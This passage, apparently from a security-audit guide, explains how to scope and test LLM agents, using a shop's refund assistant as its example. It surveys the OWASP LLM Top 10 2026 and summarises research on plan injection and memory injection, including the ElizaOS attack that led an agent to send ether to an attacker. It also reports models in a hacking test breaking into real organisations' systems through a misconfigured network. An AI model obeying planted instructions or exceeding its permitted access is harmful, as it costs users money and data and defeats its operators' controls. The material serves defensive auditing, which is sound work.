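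Inside access also allows tests that bypass the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the code that should reject them, and querying the search index with different users' credentials. If a supplier's account can retrieve staff notes, the application fails the test, even if the model never repeats the notes in a reply. These tests are much closer to a conventional audit than tests that go through the model, and their results vary far less.

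White-box access seldom includes the weights of a hosted model, so normally only the provider can run tests that need them. If the application's owner runs an open model on its own computers, testers can use the weights to calculate which changes to an attack text make a particular output more likely. According to a red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, some attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the model's internal parameters.

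Clients sometimes prefer a black-box test, in which the testers get no inside information, because it seems more realistic. Inside information partly makes up for the testers' deadline, which a real attacker doesn't have, but a tester who has read the system prompt may construct an attack that no outsider would have found. The scope can therefore require testers to reproduce each finding from an attacker's real position, such as a supplier's account, and to state which inside information helped them.

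### A model that belongs to someone else

As in a conventional penetration test, the shop needs permission from any company that runs part of the system, including the model's provider, the email host and the payment company. Model providers' terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, though some allow testing they have authorised in advance. These terms differ and change, so the auditors need to read the current version and get written permission if it is unclear.

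Even when a test is permitted, a burst of hostile prompts may lead the provider to slow down or suspend the account that sent them. If the live assistant uses the same account, the shop's customers stop getting answers. The testers should use a separate account, after confirming that it has the same model, settings and filters as the live one. They should also use invented data, because the provider receives a copy of everything they send.

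The scope should specify how to handle a weakness in the model itself. The shop cannot retrain the model, but it can remove a tool or add a check in code, and it can report the problem to the provider. The contract should specify whether the auditors may report the problem themselves and how much they may disclose about the shop.

### Accounts, budgets and stop conditions

Japan AISI advises that a client's contract with outside testers cover confidential information, required security measures, subcontracting and liability. Subcontracting matters because a tester may use another company's model to generate attacks or judge results. The shop's system prompt and customer records would then reach a company the shop never agreed to share them with.

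The testers need at least two invented customers, one as the attacker and one as the victim, so that they can detect a leak between customers without exposing a real person. They also need a supplier's account and orders with known histories. Each of the victim's records contains a canary, a unique string whose appearance in a reply to the attacker proves a leak. The payment company's test mode lets the refund tool run in full without moving money.

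Most of this work belongs on a copy of the application, but differences between the copy and the original can distort the results. A test store with 50 documents will return a hostile product sheet far more often than the live store with 50,000. For a fairer test, the OWASP AI Exchange advises placing some attack texts in documents that don't rank first in a search. Smart contract auditors avoid this problem by copying the relevant state of the blockchain.

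Testers use the threat model to budget their attempts. Suppose they try 10 different attacks on each of the 12 paths and run each attack 20 times, because the outputs vary. That makes 2,400 runs. If each run takes 5 calls to the model at 6,000 tokens per call, the test uses 72 million tokens, which cost 216 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars per million. Reading all 2,400 records at two minutes each would take a person 80 hours, so labour costs much more than tokens. The client should still set a hard spending limit on the test account, since an agent can get stuck in a loop and call the model all night.

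Software has to enforce the other limits too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes hacking tests in which prompts told the company's models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic lists carefully checking every internet path before testing among the measures that could have prevented this.

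For the shop, this means the copy's mail server delivers only to test mailboxes, and a firewall blocks all other outside connections except the one to the model's provider. Before the first attack, someone should try sending an email to an outside address to confirm that it isn't delivered.

The testers stop if a real customer's data appears, if a message leaves the test environment, or if they reach the spending limit. They also need a contact who can revoke the assistant's credentials at any hour, because the assistant may keep processing queued emails after the testers have stopped.

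The scope for the shop can now stand beside one for the lending contract from the price-manipulation example.

| | Support assistant | Lending contract |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Refund money, customer data, staff notes, memory | Collateral tokens and the dollars available for loans |
| Attackers | Strangers, customers and suppliers | Anyone with a blockchain account, including users of flash loans |
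| Entry points | Emails, attachments, order details, shared documents, memory | Public functions, the exchange's price, the token contract |
| Trust boundaries | Between customers; between suppliers and the store; between model output and tools | Between the contract and the exchange; between the contract and the token; between users and owner-only functions |
| Prohibited outcomes | Refunds above min(200, P(o)); refunds without the evidence that the policy requires; private data in the wrong reply; memory influenced by someone else | Loans above 75% of the collateral's value at a price the borrower cannot move; withdrawal of another user's collateral; collateral locked after repayment |
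| Versions | Model name and settings, prompt, code, tool descriptions, document store, starting memory | Commit, compiler version and settings, addresses of the exchange and token |
| Access | Source code, prompts and logs, but no model weights | All source code |
| Environment | Isolated copy with test mailboxes and test payments | Local copy of the blockchain |
| Budget | 2,400 runs, a cap of 100 million tokens, ten working days | Six days for each of two auditors, plus a week of fuzzing |
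| Stop conditions | Real personal data, a message outside the test, the spending limit | None on a local copy; for a flaw in a live contract, a private call to the owner |
| Out of scope | Employees as attackers, the model's training, the public website | The website, the storage of the owner's keys |

### Why lines of code measure little

The six-day estimate for the lending contract comes from a common method. Auditors count the lines of code, leaving out blank lines and comments, and divide by the number they expect to review in a day. At 200 lines a day, a contract of 1,200 lines takes each auditor six days. The estimate is rough, since fifty lines of dense arithmetic can take longer than five hundred lines of routine code. But an auditor who has read every line has seen the whole program.

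The assistant might also have 1,200 lines of code, and those lines deserve the same review. But most of what makes the assistant hard to test is outside that code, including the model's weights, which can't be reviewed line by line. Fifteen more lines of code that let the assistant forward documents to any address would add a fourth harmful action and raise the number of paths from 12 to 16. Deleting one sentence from the system prompt might change the outcome of half the attacks without changing any code.

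Code coverage, the share of code that tests run, is also a poor guide to scope. In conventional software, a test that runs 90% of the lines has at least exercised most of the program. But a few ordinary emails could run nearly every line of the assistant's code, and a hostile email would run the same lines with different text, so high coverage wouldn't show that the assistant had been tested against hostile emails.

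Auditors can instead estimate the time needed from the number of paths, attacks and repeated runs, and add separate time for the conventional code review. This method gives a path from a stranger's email to a refund the same weight as one from a supplier's document to a memory note, and the number of possible attack texts on each path is effectively unlimited. But a client comparing two offers can at least see how many paths each firm intends to test and how thoroughly.

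### Minimum coverage

OWASP AI Exchange advises the parties to agree before testing starts on the minimum the testers will cover, including which layers, to what depth, and with how many test inputs. It divides an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication with other agents. The shop's assistant works alone, so the audit report can mark communication with other agents as not applicable. For the tool layer, the minimum might include direct calls to the refund function with an amount of 201 dollars, a negative amount, and another customer's order number.

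Under the guidance, testers should also confirm that each control works in ordinary use before they attack it. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, they cannot tell whether it defeated the control or the control had never been switched on.

If the testers run out of time before testing attachments, OWASP AI Exchange calls for the report to list that gap as a finding. Conventional reports also record their limitations, but usually in a separate section that the engineers making the repairs may never read. A finding can be given an owner and a deadline. Listing the gap also makes readers less likely to assume that attachments are safe because the report doesn't mention them.

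Written minimums also help clients choose a firm. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, meant to make a model break its rules. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* warns against "jailbreak-only" offers and separates simple chatbots and retrieval applications from agents that call tools. The shop could ask each bidder how it would test the path from a supplier's product sheet to a refund. A firm that sells only a fixed list of prompts for the chat window could not test that path, because it would have no way to upload the sheet.

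## Which vulnerability classes does the audit check for?

The shop's threat model shows the paths an attacker could take but doesn't list the kinds of flaw to look for along them. Many auditors start from a ranked list of ten risks that OWASP's volunteers maintain. Its third edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August 2026. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing software.

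### The ten classes, applied to the support assistant

Prompt injection ranks first. OWASP defines it as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The testers plant instructions in emails, order details, shared documents and memory notes, and check whether the assistant issues a refund, sends a reply or writes a new note as a result. The 2026 edition also covers instructions hidden in images and audio. If the assistant can read attachments, the testers should also plant instructions in the photograph that the refund policy requires.

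Sensitive information disclosure means that confidential data reaches an unauthorised person or place. The testers write to the assistant as the invented attacker and search the replies for the victim's canaries. Respan notes that the entry also covers logs, tool-call arguments and response times, so the testers search the logs and memory notes too. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, most real leaks involve no attack; a search returns a document that should never have been in the index. The shop risks this because it keeps staff notes in the data store it shares with suppliers.

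Excessive agency, in third place, lets a wrong or manipulated output lead to harmful actions, whatever caused that output. A tool may do more than the job requires, its account may have too many permissions, or a serious action may run without anyone's approval. The testers can find much of this before they send any emails. For example, if the order lookup uses a database account that can also change orders, that is a finding. The testers also call the refund function directly to check that it enforces R(o) ≤ min(200, P(o)).

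Supply chain risk comes from outside models, data and software that an attacker has tampered with or replaced. The testers list these components and compare downloaded files with the fingerprints their makers publish. They can do little of this for a hosted model, because the shop never receives the file. They should also look up every software package by name. Coding assistants sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names in advance for malicious code, a practice OWASP calls slopsquatting.

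In data and model poisoning, an attacker corrupts data used to build or supply the model, so the harm is in place before anyone sends a message. The testers upload a product sheet with a false return period and see whether any check stops it. If the shop has trained the model further on old emails, they also examine those emails. Testing the model's behaviour gives weak assurance against poisoning, because a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears.

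Unbounded consumption is excessive use of the model that the application fails to limit. It can run up a large bill, slow the service for everyone or let an attacker copy the model through its answers. The testers measure how much work one email can cause. An ordinary run of 5 calls, each using 6,000 tokens, costs 9 cents at the price assumed earlier. An email that keeps the assistant looping for 200 such calls costs $3.60, and a thousand of these emails cost $3,600, while the attacker pays almost nothing. Limiting calls and spending helps more than limiting emails per hour.

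Misinformation is wrong or unsupported output that seems credible enough for a person or program to act on. The testers can check for it without simulating an attack, by asking questions whose answers they know, including some that the shop's documents don't cover. They also compare the replies with the tool records to catch the assistant promising a refund it never issued.

Hidden context exposure means that someone obtains or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but does not show to users. Before trying to extract anything, the testers read the context and look for passwords, access keys and rules that would help a fraudster. Revealing the 200-dollar limit is harmless if the refund function enforces it. A rule that the assistant never asks for photographs on orders under 30 dollars would be more useful to a fraudster.

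Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in searches that match text by meaning. The search software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Many attacks on this step work without instructions in the retrieved text. The testers search for staff notes from a supplier's account. They also compare result counts and response times, because some systems search everyone's documents before applying permissions, and differences in either can reveal that a document exists.

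Improper output handling means the application passes the model's output to another component without checking it. The testers get the assistant to write web code, database commands or an image link, then follow the output to every place that uses it. For example, if an attacker can make the assistant put private data into the address of an image on the attacker's server, an email program that loads images automatically will send the data to that server when the recipient opens the reply.

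### What changed from 2025

Only the first two classes kept their places between the 2025 and 2026 lists. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, and misinformation from ninth to seventh. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, and the other four fell one place each. An audit report that cites "LLM06" therefore needs to give the year, because the label means excessive agency in the 2025 list and unbounded consumption in the 2026 list.

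Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that most language-model applications were simple chat windows or single-step tools when the list began. Many now change files or send messages, so a manipulated output can do more damage. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects in the same article that restricting an AI system makes it less secure, because it needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. This may be a fair warning about systems that maintain software, but it hardly applies to a support assistant, whose work doesn't require permission to refund more than the customer paid.

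Hidden context exposure replaces the narrower class of system prompt leakage and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and workflow rules. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice to assume that people can discover all of this and to keep secrets out of it. An auditor who extracts the system prompt should therefore explain what attackers could do with it, since the text alone may be of little use to them.

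Improper output handling fell in the 2026 ranking even though its entry now covers more, including code that coding assistants write and commands that take effect when a terminal displays them. HackerDNA attributes the drop to developers already knowing how to fix these flaws.

### How OWASP ranks the classes

Practitioners' votes alone determined earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its software classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that the project leads told readers "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment.

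An example with invented scores out of 100 shows what the weights do:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Suppose prompt injection scores 95 in the vote and 10 in the incident record, excessive agency 70 in both, and misinformation 30 and 90. With three quarters of the weight on the vote and one quarter on the incident record, the totals are 73.75, 70 and 45, so prompt injection stays first. With equal weights they would be 52.5, 70 and 60, and prompt injection would come last. At a quarter of the weight, the incident record can raise a class that voters overlooked, as happened with misinformation, but it rarely moves a clear favourite out of first place.

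### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti, which sells security scanners, goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

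The count can't support that much. Roughly,

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that reach a database × share filed under the right class

Suppose a million attempted attacks produce 100 recorded incidents. That count is consistent with one attempt in 10,000 succeeding and every success being recorded. It is also consistent with one attempt in ten succeeding, for 100,000 successful attacks, and only one success in a thousand being recorded.

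OWASP's explanation, which credits the effect to "mature teams", also doesn't easily account for the many teams that are not mature, whose failures should be filling the databases. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's own guidance also says that no reliable way to prevent prompt injection exists. The two claims are compatible if defenders contain injections more often than they prevent them, mostly by limiting what a manipulated model can do. An injection could then succeed without causing serious damage, leaving no incident to report.

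Under-reporting could explain the gap just as well. Vulnerability databases are mainly for alerting a product's users to fixes they need. If somebody tricks the shop's own assistant into paying a refund, no other company needs a fix. The shop has little reason to publicise the loss, and may never notice it because the payment looks like any other refund. Misinformation is easier to notice because someone who gets a wrong answer may complain publicly.

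Classification could also make prompt injection look rarer than it is. If a planted instruction makes an assistant email out customer records, the incident is prompt injection by cause and sensitive information disclosure by result, and excessive agency made it possible. Reports often describe the result better than the cause, so some prompt injections could be counted under the other classes. The project also set aside 1,075 incidents, about 14% of its collection, for lack of detail. Prompt injections would be overrepresented among these if they are harder to reconstruct than other failures.

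Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes unexploited software flaws, researchers' demonstrations, and an entry for each type of attack in a testing tool. It has 7,725 records, close to the number in OWASP's collection, though they may not be the same dataset. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates actual harm from demonstrations, on the grounds that counts that mix the two are meaningless. Such mixing probably can't explain the low count for prompt injection, however, because researchers demonstrate it so often that including their work should raise the count.

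Finally, practitioners may overrate the danger. The security company Mend.io argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners pay most attention to risks that involve an attacker and neglect failures in which the model was simply wrong. This would explain the low vote for misinformation. Practitioners also see injections succeed in their own tests, which shows that the attack is feasible but not that criminals use it often. Mend.io also claims that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but the evidence is a count of incidents, which doesn't measure their cost.

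Better data could separate these explanations. Logs from a random sample of applications, some well defended and some not, would show how many people attempt injection and how often it works. If it often worked in the weak applications but rarely in the strong ones, that would support OWASP. If few people attempted it anywhere, that would suggest practitioners overrate the risk. Comparing confidential reports to insurers with public records would show how much goes unreported. Reviewers could also reread a sample of the incidents and record the cause and the result separately. Without such figures, under-reporting and misclassification seem at least as likely as the defence effect. The shop should test for prompt injection anyway, because a rare attack can still be easy to carry out.

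### A risk list, a test catalogue and a standard

The OWASP Top 10 lists kinds of vulnerability but doesn't define what counts as passing. An application described as "tested against the OWASP Top 10" can therefore have received two weeks of work or an afternoon with a scanner.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (November 2025) catalogues methods and checklists for testing whether a system has particular weaknesses, and it also covers fairness and reliability. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which reached version 1.0 in 2026, contains requirements that an auditor can check one by one. It follows OWASP's older standard for web applications, which Respan describes as a much longer list of specific controls to verify.

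The Top 10 includes excessive agency, which here means that the shop's refund tool may have too much power. An auditor could test for this by sending the refund function a request for 201 dollars, which is over the limit. If the function rejects the request, it passes that test, but ten smaller refunds might still get through. An auditor could also check a requirement, such as that code outside the model must authorise every payment, by reading the code and confirming that every payment goes through the authorisation step. The rule inside that step could still be wrong, so the shop benefits from both kinds of check.

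Access limits what auditors can cover. An outsider can test for prompt injection by email, but testing for supply chain risk or poisoning requires knowing how the developers build the application and who supplies its data. Respan recommends listing any class the testers could not reach as untested, like any other gap in coverage.

### Where the agentic list takes over

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its 2026 LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. OWASP moves a risk to the agentic list once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and downstream consequences.

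The shop's assistant meets all three conditions, so the agentic list is the better guide to attacks through its tools and memory. That list also covers attacks between agents. But excessive agency stays on the LLM list, and OWASP advises reading both. For the shop, this probably adds few new tests, because the threat model already includes the paths through tools and memory.

### Counterparts in older audits

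OWASP also publishes a Smart Contract Top 10, which ranks access control flaws first and includes business logic errors, price oracle manipulation, flash loan attacks, missing input validation and reentrancy. The table labels each comparison "real" when the same flaw needs much the same fix, and "loose" when only part of the mechanism matches.

| LLM Top 10 (2026) | Conventional software | Smart contracts |
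|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Loose: SQL injection, which has a reliable fix | None |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Real: data exposed by missing access checks | None: data on a public chain is already readable |
| 3. Excessive agency | Real: broken access control | Real: missing access control |
| 4. Supply chain | Real: compromised software packages | Real: flaws in imported code |
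| 5. Data and model poisoning | Loose: tampered reference data | Loose: price oracle manipulation |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Real: denial of service | Loose: functions that become too expensive to run, though callers pay for their own computation |
| 7. Misinformation | None: a wrong result normally comes from a faulty line or bad data | None |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Loose: passwords left in source code | None: the code is usually public |
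| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Real for missing permissions; none for attacks on similarity itself | None |
| 10. Improper output handling | Real: web pages or databases that run unchecked input | Loose: missing input validation |

Excessive agency is the class that most closely matches a smart contract vulnerability. A contract that lets any caller use an owner-only function and an assistant that can refund any amount have the same defect, which the developer fixes by adding a check in code. The auditor can test that check without running a model.

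In both poisoned retrieval and price-feed manipulation, a correctly written program acts on false information from outside. However, the lending contract reads a single number, and an auditor can calculate from the exchange's formula how much it costs to move that number. There is no such formula for a supplier's false product sheet, because its effect depends on which passages the search returns and how the model uses them. Uploading another sheet also costs almost nothing.

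HackerDNA counts seven of the ten classes as familiar web problems in a new form. That count seems slightly high, but a good web tester can do much of this work. Some smart contract classes, such as flash loan attacks, have no equivalent on the LLM list. Re-entry isn't on the list either, but a similar flaw can occur in the assistant's ordinary code. Suppose a customer sends two emails at the same moment about a 200-dollar order. If both calls to the refund function check the total before either payment is recorded, both find that R(o) is zero, and the shop pays 400 dollars. The model may have done nothing unusual, and an auditor who worked only from the LLM Top 10 could easily miss the flaw.

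## How do auditors test for context manipulation?

Context manipulation means changing any part of what a model reads so that the model acts against the interests of its user or developer. Prompt injection is one form, and OWASP's list ranks it first, but testers still have to work out where hostile text can enter an application and how to tell whether it caused harm. They also have to test for other forms, such as false memories and altered plans, which may not look like instructions.

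### A formula for the context

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write an agent's context at a given step as

c = (p, d, k, h)

Here p is the user's prompts, d is outside data such as web pages and tool results, k is fixed knowledge, including the system prompt, and h is the stored history. Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each action it could take next. An attacker inserts a change δ into one or more of the four parts:

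c* = c ⊕ δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ β

The symbol ⊕ means insertion, and β is an upper limit on the size of the change. Testers could measure size in planted words or planted entries. For a forbidden action a*, they want to know how much the change raises its probability:

P(a* | c*) − P(a* | c)

The type of attack depends on which part of the context changes.

| Type | Part that changes | Example for the shop's assistant |
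|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's prompt, p | A customer's email claims that a manager has waived the photograph rule |
| Indirect injection | Outside data, d | A supplier adds a passage addressed to the assistant to a product sheet |
| Memory injection | Stored history, h | An earlier email has left a false note about the customer |
| Plan injection | The agent's list of steps for the current task | Somebody adds a refund to the list |

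The formula needs a fifth part to cover plan injection, because some agents write a plan at the start of a task and consult it after each step. The shop's assistant has no written plan, so its auditors can mark plan injection as not applicable.

In memory injection, an attacker with access to the database can write a false entry directly. This usually points to an ordinary flaw, such as a database without a password. An attacker without access can send a message that leads the agent to store the entry itself, and may need only an email address to do so.

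### Plan injection in two web agents

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues tested two agents that operate a web browser for their user, Agent-E and Browser-use. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps and a second component that carries them out. After every step, the planner compares progress with the plan. Browser-use has no separate planner and chooses each step based on its goal and its record of past steps.

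The attacks on Agent-E added steps to its plan. Some were unrelated to the user's task, and others concerned the same subject. To get private data, the researchers also tried a chain in which each step seemed to follow from the one before. If the user wanted a recipe, the added steps were to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send the user's address to the attacker's website.

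One study tested four attack goals with 15 cases each, running every case five times with GPT-4o as the planner. The attacker's steps produced a false answer to factual questions in 18.7% of runs when they were related to the task, and never when they were unrelated. For questions of opinion, related steps worked in 94.7% of runs and unrelated ones in 70.7%. Related steps got Agent-E to advertise a product in 78.7% of runs. Private data was obtained in 53.3% of runs with chained steps, 35.6% with related steps, and none with unrelated steps.

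(The paper's abstract calls the last difference a 17.7% increase, but it is 17.7 percentage points, or about half as many successes again. Also, 35.6% is not a possible result from 75 runs. It fits 16 successes in 45, so this category may have had fewer runs than the others.)

An auditor who had tried only unrelated steps would have recorded no thefts of private data and might have passed an agent that leaked it in half of the chained attacks.

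A second experiment used 45 browsing tasks to compare plan injection with hostile text on web pages. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The researchers then added a security warning to the system prompt and put tags around web content to mark it as data. With these defences, hostile text on web pages succeeded far less often, but chained injections into stored context still succeeded in 46% of runs on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

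The comparison favours plan injection because its attacker can already write to the agent's stored context, while the other attacker only controls a web page. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues argue that such access is realistic because agents may keep their context on the user's own device or with an outside storage company. They cite a database of the AI company DeepSeek that exposed users' chats to the public. Even so, an auditor should first check who can write to the storage. If nobody outside the company can, the 46% applies only after an attacker has broken in.

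### Testing for an unauthorised refund

A test for context manipulation has six steps:

1. Choose a source of text that an outsider can influence.
2. Choose a forbidden action that leaves a record.
3. Plant content in the source that is meant to trigger the action.
4. Run an ordinary task that brings the content into the context.
5. Record whether the action occurs.
6. Change the wording, position or timing, one at a time, and repeat.

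For the shop, the testers might choose the delivery note as the source and a refund as the forbidden action. They order a vase for 150 dollars from the invented attacker's account and record that it arrived intact. In the delivery note, they claim that staff have already approved a refund. They email the assistant from the same account and ask for a copy of the invoice. Nobody has asked for a refund, so the assistant fails the test if it pays out any money.

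The testers also need runs without the attack. Suppose the assistant pays in 3 of 20 runs with the hostile delivery note. If it pays in none of 20 runs with a harmless note, the hostile text probably caused the payments. If it also pays in 3 of the runs with the harmless note, the shop has a serious fault that the hostile text didn't cause.

The logs show how far each attack got. Sometimes the model calls the refund tool, but the refund function rejects the call. In that case the manipulation worked but the shop lost nothing, and the report should include both facts. Otherwise, the client might later replace the refund function without knowing that it was the only thing stopping the attack.

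The testers can vary the note's wording by copying the three levels from the study of web agents. The first version is a demand for a refund with no reason given. The second connects the refund to the vase. The third begins with the invoice the customer wants, moves on to a check of the order's status, and presents the refund as the result of that check.

Auditors vary the position by moving the same content from the delivery note to a product sheet, and from the beginning of the sheet to the middle. In a product sheet, the attack can also fail because the search doesn't find the passage. Auditors can vary the timing by planting the content just before the email, several emails earlier, or in a previous conversation. The same procedure works when the forbidden outcome is a leak, as in Trail of Bits' attacks on the Comet browser.

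### The refund that comes on Friday

In the delayed version, the attacker writes to the assistant on Monday and mentions, in the middle of a normal question, that the shop has already checked their photographs and will not need any more. The assistant answers the question and saves the claim in a note about the customer. On Friday the attacker asks for a refund on an intact vase, without attaching a photograph, in an email that contains nothing a filter would recognise as an attack.

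This attack has to succeed three times:

P(refund) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The testers therefore read the memory after Monday's conversation, check the context on Friday, and look at the payment record. The shop's code retrieves notes by sender address, so the second probability is close to 1 when both emails come from the same account. The probability can be much lower in applications that search their memory by meaning.

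In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately on six recent models. They hid an instruction in a document that the user gave to the assistant, to make the assistant store a false fact about the user. When the models managed their own memory, they stored false facts meant to influence later actions at rates from 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4). If the later task was related to the false fact, the memory system retrieved the fact at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. For unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate was only 13% to 18%. Friday's test email should therefore be about a refund, since the auditors would learn very little from one about opening hours.

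The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why it helps to measure each stage separately. Its rates multiply to about 3.7% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60), so it seems safe overall. But once a false memory was in its context, it acted on that memory more often than not. Its safety depended almost entirely on refusing to store the false fact, which would not have stopped an attacker who found another way to write to memory.

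The result also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything with one arrangement of documents and memory tools, but much less with arrangements modelled on other companies' products. This is another reason to test the shop's own assistant rather than rely on published results for its model.

An audit that stops after one conversation can miss a delayed attack or underestimate how often it succeeds. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. It planted one hostile passage in a tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation. When the memory system was Mem0 and another model had refined the attack texts for it, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 10% of the conversations where it first read the passage and in 21% of the later tasks.

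An attack can fail even when the system stores the hostile passage. Graphiti, another of the five systems, kept some form of the unrefined passage in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, and the attack succeeded in about 8% of them. Its searches return short statements of fact, which can leave out the hostile part of a stored conversation.

The attack's success also depends on what is already in memory. In one series of mixed tasks, the refined attack affected about 15% of later tasks with the memory system Letta. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected none. With Memora, it still reached at least one later task in 45% of the series. Auditors should therefore test the assistant with both an empty memory and a realistic one, because new and long-standing customers may face different risks.

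Auditors also need to check whether a false memory has spread, because an agent that acts on one may store a record of that action, which becomes a second false memory. Yang and colleagues found this in all five systems. If the shop deletes Monday's note after the test, a note from Friday may still record a refund without a photograph as normal practice.

### The false memory in ElizaOS

The best-known demonstration of memory injection used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The model chooses the action, and a plugin, which is a separate piece of code, holds the wallet's private key and signs the transaction. The model never receives the key, so an attacker cannot prompt the model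 to reveal it.

In a simple first attack, the researchers replied to one of the agent's posts and asked it to send 0.001 ether to their "other account". The agent did so on a test network, where the currency has no value, and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. The researchers next put tags around replies from X and told the model to treat the tagged text as data, which stopped the attack. But the defence failed if the wallet's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because the agent's history then contained a similar transaction and the new request seemed to be normal business.

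ElizaOS kept this history in one database for all its users and all the services it was connected to. The memory attack took advantage of this in six steps:

1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent the agent a long message.
2. Most of the message imitated the format of the agent's stored history and contained a false instruction to send transfers to the attacker's address. The last line was a harmless question about flowers.
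3. The agent answered only the question about flowers.
4. ElizaOS stored the entire message in the shared database.
5. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to transfer some ether.
6. ElizaOS added the stored history to the context, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker.

The user on X had written a normal request and had never seen the message on Discord. The agent's reply to the attacker also gave no sign that anything was wrong. This transfer took place on a test network, so only the simpler attack moved real money.

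The researchers also wrote to memory directly. They added an entry to the database of an agent that handles transfers on Cosmos, another group of blockchains. The agent then sent the payment to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given. This was also on a test network.

Auditors could have found the agent's central flaw without sending it any hostile text. They would store a canary, a harmless marker string, through one user's Discord account and check whether it appeared in the context for another user on X. If it did, one user could influence another's payments, and the auditors could report this before trying to write a convincing attack.

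### The benchmark and the defences

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure the danger more broadly. It simulates blockchain tasks such as transferring tokens, trading and voting. The main test had 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. They compared attacks that used false memories with attacks that used hostile text in tool results, across four models and three system prompts. The first prompt added no security advice, the second warned about harmful instructions, and the third told the agent to ask the user for confirmation before any transaction. The table gives the results for two of the models on the trading tasks.

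| Model and system prompt | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through memory | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 75% | 96% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, security warning | 22% | 74% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4% | 44% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, standard | under 1% | 74% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security warning | under 1% | 57% | 73 of 78 |
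| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | under 1% | 36% | 61 of 78 |

Memory attacks had the higher success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, task type and system prompt. The confirmation prompt helped, but it made GPT-4o nearly useless in this test. It also relied on the model to ask for confirmation, and the transaction still went through in more than a third of the memory attacks on both models.

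Two design features probably widened the gap. The researchers put the false memory straight into the context, so the attack didn't have to be stored and retrieved first. In a sample record they published, the memory is in a message tagged as coming from the user, while the competing attack arrived in a tool result. Developers train models to give user messages priority over tool results, so some of the gap may come from the tag. An auditor should therefore put test memories exactly where the application puts real ones.

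Further training worked better than warnings. Qwen-2.5-14B, a smaller open model, was trained on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 ordinary requests. In a test of 121 attacks on single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did its normal work. The training and test attacks were all memory attacks on short requests, so the result may not hold for longer tasks or for attackers who adapt to the training. A business that uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it like this.

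The four models in the main test are now old, and current ones may do better, but the later results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the problem persists. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of attacks on agents' memory, also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

### Why an audit of the token contract would pass

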